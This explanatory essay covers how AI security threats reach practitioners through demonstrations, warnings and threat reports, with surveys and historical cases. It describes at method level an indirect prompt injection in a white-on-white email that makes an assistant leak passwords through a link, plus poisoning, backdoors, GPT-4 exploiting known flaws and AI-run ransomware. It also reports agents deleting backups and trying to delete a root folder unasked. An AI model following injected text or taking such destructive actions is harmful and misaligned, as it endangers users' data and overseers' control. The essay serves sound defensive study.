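# Communicating AI security threats to practitioners: demonstrations, warnings, threat reports and their credibility

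## What are demonstrations, warnings and threat reports, and whom are they for?

Demonstrations, warnings and threat reports are the three main ways to tell the people who build, run and defend computer systems about dangers involving artificial intelligence, so that they can decide what to do. A demonstration shows a working attack, a warning describes a danger in words, and a threat report gives an account of attacks that its publisher has observed.

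Suppose an administrator works at a company of three hundred people. Her monitoring software raises more alerts each day than she has time to open. The company has given its staff an AI assistant that reads incoming email and can search the company's files. In one week, she receives three messages about the assistant.

Suppose a security practitioner receives three messages about AI assistants that read email. The first is a demonstration from a researcher, with a video and the code. He emailed a test account a paragraph of white text on a white background. The assistant treated the paragraph as an instruction, searched the files for passwords, and put what it found into a link to the researcher's server. The second is a warning from an industry association. Its bulletin argues that any assistant that reads mail from strangers can end up following their instructions, and advises companies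 to reduce what the assistant can open. The third is a threat report from a security company. Its investigators found the same technique used in the mailboxes of eleven customers over the spring, and they list the domains the attackers used and the order of the attackers' steps.

The case is invented, but the forms are real. A demonstration, or proof-of-concept attack, is a working attack that somebody builds to show that it can be done and not to do harm. A warning is a statement in words that a danger exists or is coming, without a working attack. A threat report is a published account of attacks that its author says have taken place. Each leaves the administrator something different to take on trust. She can run the researcher's code against her own assistant. She can search her mail logs for the security company's domains, though she has only the company's word for the eleven customers.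 With the bulletin she can follow the reasoning and consider who wrote it, and that's about all. (How far up the scale from "possible in principle" to "has cost somebody money" a demonstration reaches is a separate matter.)

*Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (Johnson, Badger and colleagues, 2016), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes security alerts from threat intelligence reports. Alerts are brief technical notices about current flaws and attacks, while threat intelligence reports are longer prose accounts of attackers, their methods and their targets. Real documents mix the forms. An alert may link to attack code, and a threat report may end with a prediction about next year, so it's safer to classify the individual claims in a document than the document as a whole.

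### Three kinds of AI threat

The hidden paragraph is an attack on an AI system. Attackers can also use AI against targets that may not use it themselves, as when a criminal has a language model write ten thousand fluent, personal emails asking firms for an urgent bank transfer. AI can also cause harm without an attacker. For example, an engineer asks an AI agent (a model that can carry out actions on a computer) to free some disk space, and the agent deletes the backups.

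NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile, a set of guidelines that was open for comment until January 2026, has three focus areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and thwarting AI-enabled attacks. None is devoted solely to harm that an AI agent causes on its own, such as deleting backups.

The words "AI threat" in a subject line don't tell a practitioner which kind of threat a message is about, and each kind needs a different remedy. For the hidden paragraph, somebody has to change the assistant or limit its access. For the fraudulent emails, the old defences still apply, such as a phone call before any transfer, but it is an open question whether they hold up against better and more numerous fakes. In the agent's case, the engineer should have withheld permission to delete.

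### The people on the receiving end

A practitioner here is anyone whose job is to build, run or defend computer systems. Practitioners differ widely in what they can do about the same message.

Analysts usually work in a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's network for signs of attack. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes how they usually divide the work: tier 1 analysts make the first pass through the alerts, tier 2 analysts investigate and escalate incidents, and tier 3 analysts look for attackers that the alerts missed. An analyst can search the logs, write a detection rule or call a colleague out of hours, but someone else normally decides whether to withdraw a product that the whole company uses.

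Analysts can most directly use indicators of compromise, which are traces of an attack they can look for, such as a network address, a domain name, the subject line of a malicious email, or a file's hash (a short fingerprint computed from its contents). Tactics, techniques and procedures describe how an attacker works, from the broad aim down to the detailed steps. In the administrator's third message, the domains are indicators, and the account of how the attackers hid instructions in an email and carried the files out through a link describes their technique. Paine, Whitehouse and colleagues (2023), in *Indicators of Compromise (IoCs) and Their Role in Attack Defence*, explain the trade-off between the two. A hash identifies one file precisely, but the attacker can change the hash just by recompiling the program. Defenders need far more effort to identify an attacker's way of working, but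 it is also far harder for the attacker to abandon. Paine and colleagues add that an indicator is not much use for defence without context, such as which attacker used it and when.

A developer who sees a demonstration can reproduce the attack, fix the flaw, or decide that it doesn't need fixing. That decision often depends on the threat model, the assumptions about what an attacker wants, knows and can reach. The researcher in the example assumed an outsider who can only send an email, which almost anyone can do. If his attack had required the administrator's password, the developer could fairly have answered that anyone with that password doesn't need the attack. Such disagreements are common. Anthropic, the AI company, uses its Claude models to find flaws in open-source software and keeps a public tally. Anthropic counts some flaws as real even though the software's maintainers are unlikely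 to fix them, for instance because the flaws fall outside the project's threat model.

The security chief decides on budgets, policy and how much risk the company will tolerate. For *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, Crowley (2026) surveyed 444 people working in security operations and, separately, 69 security leaders. Of the leaders, 74% said they apply threat intelligence to daily operations and to hunting for attackers, while 26% use it to set spending priorities. The sample of leaders is small, but the gap is wide. A threat report may therefore change what analysts search for without affecting the budget. The two groups also disagreed about whether management pays close attention to hiring and keeping security staff; 59% of the leaders said it does, compared with 32% of the practitioners. A warning that has convinced one group may not have reached the other.

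### More alerts than hours

Estimates of how many alerts a security team faces vary widely, and the field has no standard benchmark. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) puts the median organisation at roughly 100 a day and the largest near 1,000. The SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026) gives a mid-sized organisation 4,500 a day, and calculates that spending ten minutes on each would occupy nearly 94 full-time analysts. The 4,500 figure deserves some suspicion because TandemTrace, whose platform pairs analysts with AI, sponsored the paper. But even 100 alerts at ten minutes each would take nearly seventeen hours of work a day.

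Most of that work uncovers no attack. In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) recorded 15,060 alerts in a week from one of several monitoring tools at a real company. Ndichu and colleagues cite a measurement from one large operation in which about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack. When real attacks are that rare, even a good detector with a small error rate on harmless activity produces far more false alerts than true ones. Ndichu and colleagues report that analysts cope by suppressing whole classes of alert, skimming by severity, and relying on the severity score the tool assigns.

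All of these figures count automatic alerts about an organisation's own machines, so they don't measure how often practitioners ignore outside messages such as a researcher's email or an industry bulletin. They do show how little time practitioners have left for such messages, and what habits they bring to reading them.

So every recipient has to decide which threat information to act on. Johnson and colleagues advise organisations to confirm three things first: that the information is correct, that the threat is relevant to them, and that they understand the risks of using the information and of not using it. To judge credibility, the administrator asks whether the attack works as the researcher says and whether the security company has been right before. Even a working attack may not be relevant to her, because her company may use the same assistant with file search switched off, in which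 case the attack as shown would find nothing. Acting on the information also carries a risk, since switching off file search for three hundred colleagues would remove the reason they wanted the assistant.

Two competent people can believe the same warning equally and reasonably respond to it differently, because their organisations and roles differ. Johnson and colleagues observe that some organisations tolerate the occasional blocking of harmless activity, while others depend so much on uninterrupted service that they will only monitor suspicious activity. A false alarm takes up an analyst's hours, delays a developer's release, and costs a security chief money and tries colleagues' patience.

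### Telling the maker and telling the owners

Remediation means fixing the flaw. Usually the maker of a product writes a fix, and then the owners of affected systems install it or change a setting. When an AI service runs on the maker's own computers, the maker can often fix it for every customer at once, but customers generally still control their own permissions and settings.

The first of these steps is governed by coordinated disclosure, in which the person who found the flaw tells the maker privately and publishes after a fix or a deadline. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, from a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, sets out the phases: somebody discovers the flaw and reports it, the maker checks the report and ranks it against others, the maker prepares a fix, the parties inform the public, and the owners deploy the fix. The first report is private because,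 if the public learns of a flaw before a remedy exists, attackers have the advantage until one arrives.

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* gives makers a 90-day deadline for flaws the company reports in 2026. For reports from 1 January 2027, the default falls to 30 days for the most serious flaws and 45 for the rest, with a target of 7 days for flaws that attackers are already using. Once a patch exists, Anthropic will generally wait another 30 days before publishing full technical details, to give users time to install the patch.

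Chen and van der Ham-de Vos (2025) argue in *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* that reaching the owners of vulnerable machines is a separate job and needs its own name. They use "disclosure" for telling a vendor about a new flaw, and "notification" for telling the people whose machines still have a known one. Disclosure requires secrecy and negotiation, usually with a manageable number of parties. The finders of a 2017 flaw in Wi-Fi encryption started with at least six vendors, and the list grew to 84. Notification involves far more parties. After Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software, was discovered in 2014, researchers found 588,686 vulnerable machines and sent 4,648 emails covering 212,805 of them. The flaw was no longer secret, and the hard part was finding out whom to email.

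The distinction only partly applies to AI threats. The researcher with the white text can disclose the flaw to the assistant's maker, and somebody can later notify the companies that left a dangerous setting on. But ten thousand fraudulent emails involve no product flaw that a patch would fix. The model's maker can cut off the criminal's account if it learns of the misuse, but the firms receiving the emails still need a warning or a threat report.

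### Noticed, believed, acted on, acted on rightly

People who say a warning "worked" may mean that the recipient noticed it, believed it, acted on it, or took the right action. A message can fail at each of these steps separately.

Many warnings fail before anyone reads them. In the campaigns that Chen and van der Ham-de Vos review, emails bounced, spam filters caught them, and recipients had little incentive to read them. Warnings are even harder to believe when a stranger reports a problem with the recipient's server and asks them to visit a web page, because phishing emails do the same. Researchers settled on plain text partly to avoid this resemblance.

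Studies of these campaigns usually measure the third outcome. Researchers send their messages, check the systems again some weeks later, and report the remediation rate, the share of those affected who fixed the flaw. Across the email campaigns that Chen and van der Ham-de Vos collect, the rate runs from 2.25%, for misconfigured servers behind internet-connected devices, to 57% for Heartbleed. But the Heartbleed emails went out three weeks after the flaw had become public knowledge, so many owners may have acted on what they already knew. Researchers can't isolate the effect of the emails without a comparison group that received no message. The remediation rate also doesn't show whether an owner who did nothing disbelieved the email or never saw it. Questionnaires come closer to measuring belief. Researchers who study fear appeals, messages that describe a threat in order to move people to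 protect themselves, can ask participants what they intend to do, but participants may not follow through. In one study of infected home devices, 82% of the respondents who had received only an email started to clean them up, but that figure doesn't show how many finished.

In Anthropic's tally, far more flaws have been reported than fixed. By 2 November 2026 the company had reported 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of open-source projects. Maintainers had responded to 3,635 of the reports, or 71%, and had released fixes for 629 flaws, or 12%. Disbelief probably does not explain most of the gap, since outside security firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, although Anthropic sent many reports without that check. Fixes also take time, and some of the reports were only days old. Anthropic also notes that a released fix may not yet be widely installed.

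The fourth outcome is measured the least. A notification campaign hardly needs to measure it, because the flaw and the fix are both known, and anyone who applies the fix has done the right thing. With AI threats, the right response is often less clear. The administrator could block every domain on the security company's list and feel safer, but the assistant would still read strangers' mail, and the attackers would exploit that from a new domain the next day. She could ban the assistant, but her colleagues might then paste company files into private accounts. If her company had never bought the assistant, she would be right to delete all three messages, but a study that counted responses would record her as a failure.

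## What do practitioners already believe about AI threats?

Practitioners interviewed since 2025 mostly take attacks on AI systems seriously, including the hidden-paragraph attack from the administrator's three messages. Around 2020, many thought such attacks were a future problem or someone else's concern. The obstacles to acting have changed less. Practitioners still describe unclear responsibility, short schedules and defences that make the product worse.

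The evidence comes from small interview studies and a few surveys of volunteers. Most of the older studies sampled people who build machine-learning models, who often know little about security. The evidence is therefore better for learning what practitioners believe and why than for estimating how many believe it.

### Before chatbots

The early studies covered practitioners' beliefs about adversarial machine learning, the field concerned with attacks on systems that learn from data. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data so that the model learns the wrong thing. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input, such as an image or a malicious file, so that a trained model misclassifies it. An attacker can also steal a model by querying it many times and training a copy on its outputs.

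For Microsoft, Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed the developer who built the models and the person in charge of security at each of 28 organisations. All 28 said the security of their AI mattered to the business, but only six were ready to assign staff to it. One security analyst, whose main worries were targeted phishing and malware, said that attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic". Of the 25 that gave a satisfactory answer, 22 said they lacked the tools to protect their models. Ten of the 28 were cybersecurity organisations, so a broader sample would probably have shown even less interest.

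The interviewers also listed attacks and asked which would hurt the organisation most. Ten chose poisoning and two chose evasion, although academic researchers were mostly studying evasion. Siva Kumar and colleagues suggest that people chose poisoning because they remembered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users had taught to post offensive messages. If so, one famous incident influenced them more than a large research literature. But they were choosing from a list and might not have thought of the attack unaided, and only five organisations claimed a working knowledge of the subject.

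Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, asked 15 people at European start-ups to draw their systems and mark where an attack might come from. They showed participants examples only afterwards, to avoid influencing their answers. (The paper dates the interviews to 2019 but says the pandemic forced them online, so the date is probably wrong.) Seven of the 15 doubted that attackers had the motive or the ability. One, who worked in medicine, couldn't see what anybody would gain by fooling the model. The participants showed no such doubt about ordinary threats such as stolen passwords.

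Some practitioners also misjudged how an attack would reach their systems. One participant thought that a poisoner would first have to get through Google's cloud infrastructure, although an ordinary user could upload the bad data. Another had seen little abuse of an image upload feature and concluded that poisoning was no concern. A third, who worked in cybersecurity, had seen criminals exploit gaps in AI systems to commit fraud, and thought those criminals had probably never heard of adversarial machine learning.

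*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 practitioners, mostly engineers, researchers and data scientists. About 17% thought an attack on their AI within a year was likely or very likely, and half thought it unlikely. Respondents first named their most pressing security challenge, before the survey had mentioned any specific attack. Their answers included 21 mentions of adversarial machine learning, 35 of ordinary security problems and 52 of problems with data, such as leaks.

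About 17% also said that someone had got around one of their AI systems, but when the researchers read the descriptions, only five respondents (3.6%) had described an attack on machine learning. Two of those five doubted that it was deliberate. Reporting that one company in six had suffered an AI attack would therefore greatly overstate the result.

The survey included an invented threat, a pattern in the training data that deletes the model after training. Respondents rated it clearly less relevant than the real attacks, so they weren't simply agreeing with every threat they were shown, but some still reported high concern about it. Nine other people declined to fill in the questionnaire after looking at it, because they knew too little or thought the topic irrelevant to their work, so sceptics were probably under-represented.

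Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, reduced that problem by leaving security out of their recruitment notice. They hired 21 data scientists and engineers for interviews through a freelancing site. Nearly half had never heard of adversarial machine learning, and only one had ever put a defence in place. One participant, whose company offered its model to customers over the internet, believed that an evasion attack would require breaking into the company's internal systems. An attacker can often construct one from the model's answers alone.

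The interviewers then gave participants a definition and several examples, but participants formed new misunderstandings about what the attacker needs and which defences work. Only a detailed discussion cleared these up. A security bulletin usually offers a definition and a few examples too, but its readers can't ask questions. Several participants had come across the subject only in podcasts, blogs or social media, and one recalled that the podcasts went into more detail about the hacking than about the model.

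### How much access does the attacker need?

Some of the disbelief was reasonable. In the survey of 139, the most common reason for dismissing poisoning was that outsiders couldn't reach the training data, and for dismissing evasion, that they couldn't reach the inputs. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) checked this kind of objection in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*. Between April and July 2023, they asked 271 AI practitioners what outsiders could see and change in their systems, and compared the answers with what published attacks require. The study covered six types of attack: poisoning, evasion, model stealing, backdoors (planting a trigger that makes the model misbehave), and two ways of extracting information about the training data.

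Each of the six attacks was possible against some of the respondents' systems, but the published attacks often assumed more access than attackers would have. This mismatch was clearest for queries, the inputs an outsider can send to a model.

| Queries | Evasion papers needing this many | Model-stealing papers needing this many | Share of respondents allowing this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 36.5% |
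| Under 100 | 2 | 5 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 8 | 9 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 1 | 16 | 7.4% |
| Over 100,000 | – | 10 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | – | – | 15.6% |

The remaining 19% didn't answer. Companies tended to allow either almost no queries or unlimited queries, while researchers focused on the range in between. Judging by query limits alone, an attack that needs 1,000 queries could work on about 24% of these systems, and one that needs only a handful could work on up to 44%.

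The gap was similar for poisoning. Most of the poisoning papers in the comparison assumed an attacker could alter between 10% and 30% of the training data, but at most about a tenth of respondents took that share of their data from public sources. However, while about 72% of respondents said outsiders had no access to their training data, at least four in ten of these collected part of it from public sources, where an attacker could plant poisoned data.

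Grosse and colleagues relied on what respondents knew about their own systems, and warn that the real exposure may be larger than reported. They found no link between a respondent's knowledge of AI security and how open the system was. They suggest that openness may depend on the business model or the application instead. If so, a warning that educates the engineer may leave the system as open as before.

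The survey was about models that companies build or train, and the researchers didn't send it to people who said they worked only with tools such as ChatGPT. Its results shouldn't be applied to an assistant that reads email. Anyone can send text to such an assistant, so the objection about access is much weaker there, though it still applies to the files the assistant can open.

### Prompt injection and agents

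The hidden paragraph is an example of prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions into text that a language model will read. The injection is called indirect when the text reaches the model through an email or web page. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026) cites two specialist bodies that recognise the threat. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, put prompt injection first in its 2025 list for language-model applications. Microsoft's Security Response Center describes the indirect form as one of the most common techniques in real incidents. Ordinary practitioners may not share these experts' views.

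In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) directly asked 12 practitioners, recruited at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity and through a university's alumni board. Concern about attacks on machine learning was significantly associated with a background in security (p = 0.017 and 0.035 in two results) but not with a background in machine learning (p = 0.101 and 0.056). The p-value is the probability of a link at least that strong arising by chance if none exists. The contrast is fragile because the sample was small and one of the machine learning results only just missed the usual cut-off of 0.05.

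The older studies of machine-learning engineers plausibly understate how seriously security staff take the threat. In the survey of 139 people, those who already knew about these attacks were more worried by them, and staff of security companies rated several attacks as more relevant than others did, though this pattern may not hold generally.

In a second study, Kakkad and colleagues had 15 students play two security games, one of which involved corrupting a shop chatbot's training data. Afterwards, more of them disagreed that machine learning and security are unrelated. The students were all security enthusiasts who had volunteered, and there was no comparison group, so the result is weak evidence of how busy administrators would respond.

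Developers of AI agents have more immediate experience. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers from different product teams at IBM. Fourteen raised the risk that an agent would leak confidential or personal information, ten that it would damage connected tools and data or expose them to attack, and eight that it would break the rules its developers had set. One developer's agent had alarmed the company's security team when, with no attacker involved, it tried to find and delete the root folder, which contains everything else on the machine.

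The counts show how many people brought up a theme, so the 25 who didn't mention attacks on tools may well have considered them a threat. Participants' awareness was probably higher because they had rated a list of risks before the interviews and because Lee and colleagues had recruited only people who had already worked on such risks. Several of the researchers were IBM employees.

*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence about security staff. Between January 2025 and April 2026, the researchers interviewed 25 people in security operations at 17 organisations: analysts, engineers, managers, security chiefs and specialists who test defences by attacking them. The interviewers presented five risks of using language models in that work, such as invented facts and leaks of private data. They deliberately left out attack techniques,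 including prompt injection and data poisoning, but participants kept bringing up both.

That is stronger evidence of acceptance than ticking an item on a list. But the researchers accepted only people with experience of language models, and found ten of the 25 through their own contacts. The conversation was also about what could go wrong with language models, so it doesn't show whether participants would think of prompt injection on an ordinary working day, or how they would rank it against phishing. Despite their concern, most rejected the technology only for core decisions such as detecting attacks. They were keen to adopt it elsewhere and said competitive pressure left them little choice.

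### Attackers who use AI

These studies mostly cover AI that practitioners' own organisations build or use, and much less the use of AI by criminals. Grosse and colleagues cite earlier research by Mirsky and colleagues, in which 22 organisations judged 24 of 33 offensive uses of AI to be a significant threat. So practitioners took AI-assisted attacks seriously while many still thought attacks on their own models were unlikely. One possible reason is that a better phishing email is a new version of something they already dealt with every day.

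Karaosman, Rizvani and Pekaric (2026), in *Security Barriers to Trustworthy AI-Driven Cyber Threat Intelligence in Finance*, conclude that defenders at banks and consultancies underestimate what attackers can do. They base this on a review of 12 papers, six interviews and 14 survey responses. Four of the 14 respondents (29%) had directly encountered "adversarial risks", a phrase broad enough to include attacks on a bank's own AI. The claim that defenders underestimate attackers is the researchers' own judgement, and they did not compare defenders' expectations with real attacks.

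### Who is supposed to act?

In nearly every study, some participants accepted that a threat existed but considered it someone else's responsibility. In 2020, many security analysts assumed that popular machine-learning libraries had already been tested against attacks, because large companies had released them. Organisations that rented their AI expected the provider to secure it. Four of the 15 start-up participants passed responsibility to clients or other teams.

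Data scientists told Mink and colleagues that responsibility for defence lay with the security team, the web developers or the owner of the company. Several had no contact with their security teams. One who built models for a bank said the security team would be the first line of defence, but that their own team had never worked on a project with it. That security team could not have stopped a dishonest client from extracting data through ordinary queries.

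Agents have made it harder to settle who is responsible for security risks, because developers assemble them from many parts. Fifteen of the 35 IBM developers said they had limited control over risks in components that other teams had built, or considered those risks outside their job. In one case, another team's tool introduced a vulnerability into an agent. Fixing it wasn't a priority for that team, so the agent's developers had to work around it.

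A message may therefore lead to no action even when the reader already believes the threat is real. The sender has to work out who controls the relevant setting, tool or budget, and tell that person which part of the fix is theirs.

### Disbelief or lack of time?

Practitioners repeatedly cite a lack of time and money as an obstacle to protecting their models. One engineer interviewed by Mink and colleagues said short project schedules left no time or energy for defences. Another, at a defence contractor, said enough specialists would cost millions of dollars a year. Some defences also make a model less accurate, and a participant who worked with a bank said the bank would refuse them because lower accuracy meant losing money.

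The IBM developers gave similar reasons. Twenty-two of the 35 mentioned the engineering cost of protective measures, 12 the loss of performance, ten competing business priorities and nine time pressure. Many of their defences restricted the agent, for instance by giving it fewer tools or making it ask permission, and one developer said the agent became less valuable the more he limited its tools. Seventeen also worried that their controls were unreliable, often because the controls themselves used language models.

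Some practitioners still have doubts. Eight of the IBM developers said they had to separate hype from what agents could really do before they could decide which risks deserved work. Interviews may understate this doubt, because people who dismiss the whole subject are unlikely to volunteer, and a developer may find it easier to blame a deadline than to tell a researcher that the threat seems exaggerated. Still, practitioners who already work with AI mention cost and ownership far more often than they express outright disbelief. Telling them again that prompt injection is possible will probably add little. It would be more useful to tell them what access the attack needs, what the remedy would cost them and how well it works.

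When Lee and colleagues asked developers to rank risks, some gave higher priority to risks that nobody yet knew how to fix and put off those with a straightforward solution.

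## What does a proof-of-concept attack prove?

A proof-of-concept attack proves that someone with the demonstrator's access and tools can carry out the attack on the same target. This refutes any claim that it couldn't be done. A single success doesn't show how often the attack works, how much it costs or whether criminals will use it, yet people who publish demonstrations often make claims about all three.

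The researcher's white-text attack disproves the claim that the assistant never follows instructions in an email. But if he has only one success to show, the attack could still be very unreliable. Even if it works only one time in twenty, he can keep trying and film the attempt that succeeds. Ten successes in ten tries would give the administrator much stronger evidence that the attack is reliable, because an attack with a true success rate below about 74% would achieve that less than 5% of the time.

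A low success rate may still be good enough for an attacker. A criminal who can send ten thousand emails for almost nothing would be happy with one success in twenty, but a spy who gets one attempt before the target's analysts notice would look for a more reliable attack.

### Five stages of evidence

The evidence for an attack can reach any of five stages.

| Stage | What puts a claim there | What would move it up |
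|---|---|---|
| Possible in principle | An argument from how the system works | A working attack on a named target, with the attacker's access spelled out |
| Works in a test | Success on a system that the researcher set up | Success on the product as customers run it, over repeated tries |
| Works on a deployed system | Success against the real product with its defences on | An observed attack by somebody who meant harm |
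| Seen in real attacks | Logs, malicious files or victims | A record of what the victims lost |
| Causes measurable loss | Money paid, data stolen or working days lost | – |

Demonstrators can bring a claim as far as the third stage by their own work. After that, somebody has to catch an attacker. (Attackers don't wait for demonstrators, of course, and investigators sometimes find an attack in use that no researcher had thought of.)

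Demonstrators can help readers predict whether attackers will adopt a new technique. Readers need to know the cost of each success, including failed attempts and the expert's time, and how the technique compares with existing tools. If an ordinary phishing kit steals the same passwords for less money, criminals have little reason to switch. Readers also need details of the target so they can compare it with their own set-up.

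### Demonstrations before AI

The best-known story of a demonstration silencing a sceptical company comes from L0pht, a group of hackers who shared a loft in Boston in the 1990s, but its members don't agree on which flaw was demonstrated. Their website quoted a reply they attributed to Microsoft, that a vulnerability was "completely theoretical", above their slogan, "Making the theoretical practical since 1992." When Jericho (2017), in *That Vulnerability is “Theoretical”!*, tried to find out which flaw had prompted the reply, one member thought it might have been in the protocols Windows used for remote access, and another in the way Windows NT handled passwords. Nobody could confirm either.

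The hacker group L0pht wrote L0phtCrack, a program for recovering Windows NT passwords. Microsoft advised users to choose strong passwords. *Hackers keep the heat on Windows NT security* (Lange, 1997) reports that Mudge, a member of L0pht, answered that the program could recover any password of up to 14 characters in about three days on an ordinary computer of the time. Microsoft's Mike Nash objected that the attacker first needed an administrator's password to reach the file in which Windows stored the others. L0phtCrack showed that a strong password no longer protected people once somebody had stolen that file, but not that an outsider could steal it, although hackers pointed to known methods, such as eavesdropping on the network. L0pht promised that the next version would work without an administrator's password, but had not yet substantiated that claim, as Nash pointed out.

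There is some evidence that L0pht's demonstrations changed Microsoft's behaviour. In the oral history *‘Microsoft Was Freaking Out’* (Fisher, 2018), L0pht member Weld Pond recalls that a colleague published a flaw in Internet Explorer 4 together with a working exploit. The group also put up a page that froze the computer of anyone who clicked on it, which demonstrated the flaw without doing real damage. Microsoft then wrote to the group and offered to fix such flaws if L0pht reported them to the company before publishing.

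The order of events and the content of the offer both suggest cause and effect. But this is one side's memory, twenty years later, and L0pht had confronted Microsoft with a working attack and bad publicity at the same time, so much of the effect may have come from the publicity. The Washington Post's *A disaster foretold* reports that when L0pht members told software makers about bugs, company officials often asked whether anybody else knew.

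In October 2010 Eric Butler, a software developer, released Firesheep, a free browser add-on that let anyone on an open Wi-Fi network take over other people's accounts with a couple of clicks. It worked because many websites encrypted only the login page. Specialists had known for years that the attack was possible, but Butler showed that it took no skill.

Facebook let users encrypt their whole session in January 2011, and Twitter did so in March. Firesheep probably hurried them along, but Gmail had made encryption the default nine months before Firesheep appeared, and Facebook had another reason to act that January, because somebody was stealing Tunisian users' passwords during the uprising there. Encrypted pages didn't become the majority on the web until about 2017. By then Edward Snowden had revealed mass surveillance, website owners could get the necessary certificates free, and browsers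 had begun to warn about unencrypted pages.

The 2015 Jeep hack is the demonstration most likely to have caused a change. Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee over the mobile phone network while *Wired* journalist Andy Greenberg was driving it on a highway. Greenberg's article appeared on 21 July, and Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles three days later.

The two researchers had told the company about the flaw months earlier, and it had released a fix the week before the article. Owners had to install the update from a USB stick or have a dealer do it. So the private report probably led to the fix, and the public demonstration turned an optional update into a recall. The US road-safety regulator was also about to fine the company $105 million for mishandling earlier recalls, which probably made the company less willing to resist this one.

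Two other demonstrations on cars make the causal story more believable. In 2013 Miller and Valasek attacked a Ford and a Toyota through a cable inside the car, and Toyota replied that its concern was attacks from outside. The later remote attack removed that objection. Around 2010, academics in California and Washington state had taken over a General Motors car remotely, but they told the company privately and didn't name the model in public. General Motors took nearly five years to fix the problem fully. Both remote attacks worked, and the one with a named car and a frightened journalist got a recall in three days. But these cases can't separate the effect of a working attack from the effect of publicity, which would take a controlled trial.

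### GPT-4 and the known flaws

Fang, Bindu and colleagues reported in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (April 2024) that GPT-4 could exploit 87% of a set of 15 known flaws in open-source software. They recreated the flaws on isolated machines and gave the model a web browser, web search, a command line and the public description of each flaw. Their program was 91 lines long. GPT-3.5 and eight openly available models exploited none.

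The 87% counts a flaw as exploited if any one of five tries succeeded. GPT-4 succeeded in 40% of individual tries. Without the description of the flaw, it exploited only one of the 15 (7%), even with five tries at each. It picked out the right flaw a third of the time but could seldom exploit it. The 87% therefore measures how often GPT-4 could exploit a flaw that somebody else had found and described.

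Fang and colleagues also estimated that a run cost $3.52 on average, which comes to $8.80 per successful exploit at a 40% success rate. They compared this with $25 for a human expert, assuming half an hour's work at $50 an hour. They were right to include the failed runs, but the human figure is a rough estimate, and the $8.80 leaves out the time the researchers spent checking by hand whether each attack had worked.

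The comparison with existing tools was weaker. Two free security tools, ZAP and Metasploit, also scored 0%, but as the paper acknowledges, neither can exploit flaws on its own, and the researchers couldn't run them on several of the flaws. Others tend to omit these qualifications when they repeat the result. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) gives the 87% but not the 40% in its account of the experiment, and it describes the free tools as commercial scanners.

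For ethical reasons, the researchers left the prompt out of the public paper and offered it on request, so a sceptical reader couldn't simply rerun the experiment. Chris Rohlf, a security researcher, raised a more serious objection soon after publication. Working exploits for many of the flaws were already online, and the agent could search the web, so it might have found and adapted somebody else's attack. Fang and colleagues had checked whether GPT-4 was reciting attacks from memory. It exploited nine of the eleven flaws that were newer than its training data, so memory can't explain those successes, but web search still could. Attackers can search the web too, so the objection matters less to a defender with unpatched software than to anyone measuring GPT-4's own skill.

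This was a second-stage result, from a test on 15 flaws that the researchers had chosen partly because they could reproduce them. The broader inference was that language-model agents would make exploitation cheap and easy to repeat on a large scale. Later models have largely borne that out, and the paper's main reassurance, that models were poor at finding flaws themselves, no longer holds. Google announced in May 2026 that it had caught the first AI-written exploit for a flaw unknown to the software's maker. Three months later, an agent took only four hours to write a successful attack on a macOS flaw, according to TNW's *Researchers used AI to build a WeChat worm*. These later results don't show what GPT-4 could do in 2024, so Rohlf could have been right about the experiment. But a security chief who took his criticism as a forecast would have been badly prepared for 2026.

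### The ransomware that nobody had released

Ransomware is malicious software that locks or steals a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment. In August 2025 the Slovak security company ESET announced that it had found the first known ransomware powered by AI, which it named PromptLock. ESET found the program on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files to see whether security products recognise them.

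The program belonged to researchers at New York University. The lead author, Md Raz, told CyberScoop that they had uploaded it themselves during final testing (*NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed 'PromptLock'*). ESET identified the origin in an update on 3 September, after the researchers got in touch.

ESET's press release of 27 August (ESET, 2025) already called the program a proof of concept, while adding that the threat was "very real". Anyone who read that sentence knew that ESET had no victim. The common account, which also appears in NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection*, is therefore too harsh in saying that ESET mistook an experiment for a criminal's work. Many people saw only that a security company had discovered AI ransomware, and assumed it was already being used in attacks. Raz thought the coverage was widespread because the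 program was presented as "in the wild", and he was pleased that defenders were talking about it.

In *Ransomware 3.0*, Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025) had two openly available OpenAI models run an attack without human help. The program contained instructions in plain English, and the model wrote new code from them each time. The researchers planted ten sensitive files each on a personal computer, a company server and an industrial controller. The smaller model found 63% of the files on average and the larger one 69%, though both found fewer than half on the controller. Across ten runs, the code worked 65% of the time for stealing files, 85% for encrypting them and 95% for destroying them.

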